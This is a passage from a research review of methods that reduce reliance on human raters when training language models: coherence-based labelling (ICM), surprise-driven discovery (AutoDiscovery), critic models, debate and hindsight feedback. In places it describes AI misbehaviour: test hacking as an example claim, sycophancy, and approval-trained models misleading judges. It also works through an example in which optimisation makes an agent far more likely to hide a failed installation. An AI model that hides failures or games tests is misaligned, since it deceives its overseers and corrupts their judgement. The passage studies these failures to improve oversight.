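Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

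1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests.

The table scores four ways to label them. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of logs | $I(D)$ | Score, $\alpha = 1$ | Score, $\alpha = 50$ |
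|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.4 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.0 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 | −3.7 | −183.3 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.2 | −14.3 |

The first row fits the usual meaning of "harmless", so each label is easy to predict from the others. The last row is even more predictable, because a model that has seen three "true" labels will predict a fourth. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty for contradictions gives the last row the lowest score, but with $\alpha = 50$ it would score highest. Wen and colleagues likewise found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm also fixes contradictions directly.

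A set of 2,000 claims has $2^{2000}$ possible labellings, far too many to try. ICM therefore builds up the labels step by step.

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another claim, or returns to an earlier one, and chooses the label that the model finds most probable given the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, it tries the consistent options for that pair and keeps the best.
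4. It accepts the change if the score rises. If the score falls by $d$, it accepts the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

The temperature $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of acceptance at $T = 10$ and a 14% chance at $T = 1$. The search can therefore escape from a poor set of labels early on, and it accepts fewer changes that lower the score later.

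The next table shows the accuracy of Llama models that learned from different labels.

| Task | ICM's labels | GPT-4o's labels | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% (true labels) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% (true labels) |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% (crowd workers' labels) |
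| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% (true labels) |

Accuracy with ICM's labels was within about a percentage point of accuracy with true labels on three tasks, and higher than with crowd workers' labels on the fourth. One task was to identify a blog author's gender, which people got right only 60% of the time, so the model learned something there that human raters could not have taught it.

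### An assistant trained without raters

Wen and colleagues also had the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of answers, using a version of ICM. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels for the same pairs, then used each reward model to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

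The human-supervised reward model was more accurate than the ICM model on average, and clearly more accurate on two hard sets of comparisons. But when it was trained on only 512 human labels, it was 6% less accurate than the ICM model trained on 5,000 unlabelled pairs. ICM may therefore be most useful where good human labels are scarce.

This experiment is close to the fourth test of inheritance, because the researchers changed the judgements and trained again. A less sycophantic assistant when trained without human labels, for example, would have been good evidence that raters contribute to sycophancy. But Wen and colleagues reported only overall quality in each category. The scores also came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, which could share any biases common to Anthropic's raters.

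### Coherent mistakes

ICM can find only concepts the model already has. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not have learned this arbitrary preference beforehand, and ICM did no better than chance.

A widespread misconception is a more serious problem. If the pretraining text repeats a falsehood and its implications, the false labels will predict one another well, and so will the answers of a human simulator, a model that reports what people would believe. In the four-claim example, a base model trained mostly on text praising lying and cheating might score the second row higher.

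Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, provide indirect evidence that labels can be coherent without being true. They used ICM to label answers to survey questions the way a particular country or political group would. Given examples with these labels, a model correctly predicted American political groups' answers 81.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% when given examples with the groups' real answers. With equally accurate but less coherent labels, its accuracy was about eight points lower. Democrats and Republicans disagree on many of these questions, yet the method found coherent labels for both, so coherence alone can't show which of two opposing views is right.

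The TruthfulQA result is weaker evidence against this objection than it seems. The test consists of questions that many people get wrong, but ICM's 90.9% overstates how well it can separate truth from misconception without help. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that the consistency rule for this test used the true labels. Two answers to a question had to get the same label if both were really true or both false. For example, a model asked for the biggest European city that does not host its national government might be unsure about Moscow but know that London is wrong. Because both answers are wrong, the rule would force the model to reject Moscow too.

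Shrivastava and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the ICM paper, also found that much simpler methods work almost as well as ICM. Giving the base model a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the gap between its performance with no examples and with many correctly labelled ones. The examples apparently made the task clearer even when their labels were wrong. Using the model's own predictions as examples, with contradictions removed, closed 83–100% of the gap.

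With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, true labels improved accuracy by roughly another 10 points, but the simple unsupervised methods gained much less or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at that size. When they ran ICM's published code on Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to 46%, and a developer without true labels would not have known when to stop.

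In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something other than truth stands out in the data. They took pairs of solutions to math problems, one right and one wrong, and added a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most of the methods they tested lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

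These tests didn't include ICM itself, but they covered a similar method that needs less compute and several methods that read a model's activations. They show that removing the raters doesn't necessarily remove sycophancy, because agreement with someone in the prompt may be the pattern in the data that a model picks up most easily. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding correct labels for easier questions, helped only in some cases.

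### Rewarding surprise

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that explores scientific datasets without a research question from a person. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes a program to test it on the data, and reads the result. The reward is higher the more the result changes the model's belief in the hypothesis, whereas coherence favours what the model already believes.

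To measure this, AutoDiscovery asks the model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after it sees the result. If it answers yes $k_{\text{prior}}$ times before and $k_{\text{post}}$ times after, two beta distributions represent its beliefs:

$$\text{before: } \mathrm{Beta}(1+k_{\text{prior}},\; 1+n-k_{\text{prior}})$$

$$\text{after: } \mathrm{Beta}(1+k_{\text{prior}}+k_{\text{post}},\; 1+2n-k_{\text{prior}}-k_{\text{post}})$$

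A beta distribution spreads belief over the numbers from 0 to 1, and the mean of $\mathrm{Beta}(a,b)$ is $a/(a+b)$. Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence of the posterior distribution from the prior. In the original version, surprise counted only if the mean reached or crossed 0.5.

Suppose the model outputs yes 24 times out of 30 before the test and 3 times out of 30 after it. Its belief goes from $\mathrm{Beta}(25, 7)$, with a mean of 0.78, to $\mathrm{Beta}(28, 34)$, with a mean of 0.45. The Bayesian surprise is about 7.6, and the result counts as a surprise. If the model output yes 9 times after the test, the mean would be 0.55 and the result would get no reward, although the evidence had clearly lowered the model's confidence. In February 2026 the developers replaced this all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in the mean.

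AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new one builds on the results above it. To choose which branch to extend, it adds a bonus for rarely tried branches to each branch's rate of surprises:

$$\frac{\text{surprises in the branch}}{N} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\log N_{\text{parent}}}{N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tests in the branch, $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number in the larger branch it belongs to, and $C$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose one branch has produced 8 surprises in 20 tests and another has produced 1 in 4 tests. With $C = 1$ and $N_{\text{parent}} = 24$, they score 0.96 and 1.51, so the search tries the second branch next, even though a smaller share of its tests produced surprises.

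With 500 hypotheses per dataset, AutoDiscovery found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods across 21 datasets. People with advanced degrees in science or technical subjects also found 67% of these surprising. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model called surprising, interesting or useful, the figure was 11–21%. Measuring how a model's beliefs change is evidently much more informative than asking it what it finds surprising.

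Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) reports that researchers generated more than 46,000 hypotheses in the first few months after the system's release. In September Ai2, the institute that develops AutoDiscovery, announced that the system had found an unexpected signal in a much-studied cancer dataset and that researchers at Providence had since confirmed it.

### Why surprise is not importance

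A result can overturn a confident belief about something that hardly matters. The people who rated the hypotheses for surprise found those AutoDiscovery produced using Bayesian surprise no more interesting or useful than those from the other rewards. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average usefulness ratings were 0.79 for Bayesian surprise and 0.78 to 0.80 for the alternatives.

A surprising result is also more likely than an expected one to be a fluke. Suppose the model's beliefs are right about 475 of 500 hypotheses. If chance makes 5% of those 475 tests misleading, they produce about 24 false surprises. If tests of the 25 mistaken beliefs expose 80% of them, they produce only 20 real surprises. The more the model already knows, the larger the share of flukes among its surprises, so someone has to repeat the surprising tests on new data. Two annotators judged about 98% of a sample of AutoDiscovery's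 experiments valid and faithfully carried out, but a valid experiment can still give a misleading result by chance.

The model also evaluates the evidence itself. Some chat models treat p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as opposite findings, and a model that does this could count a result as surprising when the data barely differ.

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure, the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent rewarded for failed predictions keeps watching random static because it can never learn to predict it. Rewarding the agent for improving its predictions avoids this, since its predictions of static cannot improve. Amayuelas and colleagues also note that AutoDiscovery stores its findings in the search tree and does not update the model. Surprise therefore guides its search, but nobody has shown that it would work as a reward for training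 a chat model.

Because the model never changes, the original system could count the same finding as a surprise repeatedly. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its initial belief. The average number of surprises in a run fell from 85 to 53. Human experts judged that earlier findings already implied 25–30% of the surprises they reviewed. Filtering out predictable hypotheses and favouring unfamiliar ones led the search to 31% more new findings, whereas correcting the reward alone did not increase the number.

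### Giving raters more information

Developers can also keep human approval as the standard but give raters more information, for example by having a model point out possible errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. For naturally occurring errors in model-written code, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported some bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

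Even an imperfect critic could greatly improve a search. In the earlier ten-step example, the success rate could not exceed 64%, even with unlimited attempts, because the judge accepted 30% of wrong answers. If critiques halved the judge's errors, the limit would rise to 78%. But OpenAI trained its critic with RLHF, so the critic may miss whatever its raters missed.

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, whereas in the experiments on misleading answers, training models for approval made human judges less accurate. A likely reason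 is that each debater has an opponent with an incentive to expose its false claims.

In a debate, the opponent can expose only errors it can detect. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, show mathematically that debate can be an exact form of coherence optimisation, and that ICM is closely related. In their theory, such methods work well if the pretrained model's expectations are close to the truth. If both debaters learned the same misconception from pretraining text, neither is likely to challenge it.

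Hindsight feedback, which raters give after seeing the consequences, doesn't depend on a model to find the error. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, it produced a much more useful assistant than immediate feedback did.

Showing judges the real outcome only some of the time may not be enough to correct their bias. In the software-installation example, a judge who saw only the log preferred a hidden failure to a visible one 86% of the time. If judges learned the real outcome in half of all comparisons and rated the two failures equally in those cases, they would still prefer the hidden failure 68% of the time overall, a reward gap of about 0.75. At $\beta = 0.1$, optimisation would multiply the odds of hiding a failure by more than 1,000. Many consequences also take years to appear, and a simulated outcome is only as accurate as the model that produces it.

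### Which blind spots would remain

The table compares the approaches on four kinds of error. Most entries are inferences from how the approaches work, because no experiment has compared them directly.

| Source of the error | Coherent labels | Surprise | Better-informed raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters miss an error that the model can recognise | Could remove it | Could remove it only if a dataset exposes it | Critiques and debate could remove it |
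| Raters and pretraining text share a misconception | Would probably keep it | Could expose it if data contradict it | Only hindsight is likely to expose it |
| Raters favour agreement or polish | Would remove the raters' influence, but the model may favour the same features | Doesn't address it | Could reduce it, if raters care more about the errors they now see |
| The question is one of taste or values | Would return a view common in the pretraining text | Gives no signal | Would keep the raters' preferences |

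A developer could combine coherent labels with human ones by asking people only about questions where the model's confidence is low. Mahbub and colleagues found that, for groups that are rare in pretraining text, human labels on such questions helped more than the same number of labels on arbitrary questions. This saves effort, but people would never check a misconception to which the model assigns high confidence.
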